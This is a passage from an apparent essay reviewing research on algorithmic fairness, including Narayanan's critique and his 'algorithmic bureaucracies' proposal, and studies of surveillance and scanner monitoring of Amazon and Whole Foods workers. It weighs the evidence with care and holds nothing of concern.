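Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, became disillusioned while writing it, and moved on to other subjects. He now argues that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, so it is a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair in isolation. Even if COMPAS had treated Black and white defendants identically, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit.

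Narayanan's less familiar example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the products can predict how well someone will do a job. When journalists tested one tool that scored video interviews, they got a much higher score by digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate. Narayanan suspects employers buy such software partly to avoid admitting they don't know how to hire well. In that case, the software is a bandage over a broken hiring process, and making it fair is "a bandage for a bandage."

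Gangadharan and Niklas had similarly warned in 2019 that fair algorithms may not save a shrinking welfare state. Narayanan also agrees with them that unequal statistics can be a symptom of deeper problems and that choosing between values is political. He draws on Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*.

Narayanan and Gangadharan differ over what to do next. Narayanan wants researchers to design better "algorithmic bureaucracies," organizations in which officials, rules and software make decisions together. Designers would state the organization's goals publicly, count the cost of human review, and give people explanations and a way to appeal. He points to the Netherlands, where the government resigned in 2021 after a scandal over an automated system that accused people of welfare fraud. He thinks critics who focus on social structures have been limited to "somewhat blunt" questions, such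 as which systems anyone should build at all. He calls those questions vitally important, and Gangadharan's idea of refusal raises them.

For people who already depend on a service, Narayanan's proposals seem more useful in the short run. An explanation and an appeal would help people Los Angeles' Coordinated Entry System turns down for housing, while refusing the system could leave them homeless. But an appeal can change only one decision, and Gangadharan wants people to be able to get rid of the system. Narayanan leaves such choices to democratic politics. He also notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, so the people these systems harm may well be outvoted.

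The disagreement is partly about whether small improvements delay larger ones. Narayanan says that many scholars assume they do, but that the assumption is hard to test. If it is wrong, campaigners lose little by accepting a fairer algorithm now while still trying to abolish it.

### Inside Amazon's warehouses

Our Data Bodies next studied surveillance at Amazon, working with United for Respect, which organizes workers, and Athena, a coalition of worker centers. *Tracked & Targeted* (Gangadharan, Arberry and colleagues, 2023) presents interim findings from interviews with 21 current and former workers, including warehouse staff, drivers and managers. Most of them were women, and most were not white.

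The researchers present much of the material through four characters, each a composite of several people's accounts. This protects workers from retaliation, but readers can't tell how many people described a particular experience. Many interviewees had also gone out of their way to talk to the researchers, so they may have had more complaints than most Amazon workers.

Their account centers on the scanner, which shows a worker which item to handle next and records how quickly the worker does it. Amazon's software tracks the rate of scanning and "time off task," the time a worker spends not completing tasks. If the rate drops too low, managers are notified automatically. The worker may then receive an automated write-up, and further write-ups can lead to dismissal.

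Malcolm, one of the composites, scanned about 360 items an hour at his peak. Managers used that figure against him when he slowed down. Walking to the break room could take eight minutes. Another composite, Akilah, said workers urinated in water bottles or held it in for hours because they feared a write-up.

Workers linked this monitoring to their mental health. Malcolm felt that someone was looking over his shoulder even at home, and Nia, who had worked in a warehouse and then as a driver, sometimes woke up crying before work. The connection is plausible, but ten-hour shifts, injuries and money worries could have similar effects, and the interviews can't separate these causes.

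Amazon workers also struggled to get their own task data or camera footage when they wanted to dispute a claim that they had underperformed or done something wrong. Some began collecting their own evidence, including a driver who recorded himself. The surveillance also did little to protect workers. Cameras covered almost everywhere indoors, but not the parking lots, where workers' cars were regularly broken into.

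The report contains no reply from Amazon to these findings, though it quotes the company as saying it put cameras in delivery trucks partly "to set up drivers for success." Gangadharan and colleagues write that the surveillance "fuels a corporate deviousness" meant to control how workers behave. That is a claim about Amazon's intentions, and although workers can describe what the system does to them, they are not well placed to know why Amazon designed it that way.

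For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers from worker-run online forums, mostly men and mostly in their twenties. This rather different group described the same scanners, pressure and isolation. Workers on the forums reported that new pickers had to collect more than 200 items an hour and that the target rose to 420 in peak season, which makes Malcolm's figure believable.

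Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described a larger role for managers. When a scanner logged a worker out or a conveyor line broke down, the system could count the lost time against the worker. A manager could accept the worker's explanation and clear the record, or issue a warning. One worker, whom the system had wrongly recorded as being on a break, thought she was lucky to get on well with her managers. Workers could already see their hourly rate on a screen, but they also needed a way to correct it that did not depend on a manager's goodwill.

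In both studies, workers tricked the scanner. Some of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees printed barcodes and scanned them in one place instead of walking to each shelf, or asked a friend to scan an item for them while they were away. Gangadharan and colleagues present workers' tactics as ways of coping with, and refusing, dehumanizing management. Cheon and Erickson compare them to the games factory workers play to get through dull jobs, which can also help the employer by raising output. Not all of these tactics count as refusal, because a picker who prints barcodes to improve her rate is still trying to meet Amazon's target.

 

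Cheon and Erickson found little evidence of collective action, and suggest this may be because Amazon closely monitors and thwarts attempts to organize. Akilah did say that she and her coworkers had all stopped scanning a couple of times to demand bonuses and raises.

*Whole Worker Surveillance* (Glaberson, Tucker and Solki, 2026), an illustrated booklet from Georgetown Law's Privacy Center, offers similar evidence from Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon bought in 2017. It draws on surveys and interviews from 2024 to 2026. One worker ended up on a list for falling 75 scans short of an unannounced target. Of 31 workers who believed that Whole Foods monitored their in-person interactions, 68 percent said this made them less likely to discuss unionizing or stopped them altogether.

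The sample is very small, and the percentage leaves out workers who did not think the company was watching. Workers at a Philadelphia store voted to unionize in 2025, so surveillance does not make organizing impossible. But Gangadharan had argued that refusal needs to become collective, and collective refusal is harder when coworkers are afraid to talk to each other.

### What this means for AI policy

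Gangadharan says little in these works about the laws, standards and institutions that govern how people build and use AI, and nothing about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Amazon report calls on policymakers to challenge the company's management culture and hold it accountable. It does not propose a limit on scan rates or a legal right for workers to see their records, although its findings would support both.

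According to her LSE profile, her research criticizes the limits of ethical frameworks for combating bias in algorithms and AI, which is close to her 2019 position. In May 2025 she chaired an LSE event called "The power of data," though this does not show that she agreed with its speakers.

A 2025 discussion in London addressed whether people should participate in AI or abolish it. Gangadharan's work contains support for both positions. Fraser's idea of participatory parity supports giving people an equal part in decisions, and some of the campaigners she and Niklas interviewed wanted welfare recipients to help design automated systems. Campaigners against LASER, however, wanted to end the program rather than improve it.

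In her 2019 post, Gangadharan wanted people to have the power to "contest and reject" technologies of control. That is a demanding standard for participation. If Amazon asked warehouse workers to help set scan rates but kept the final decision, they still could not reject a rate that was injuring them.
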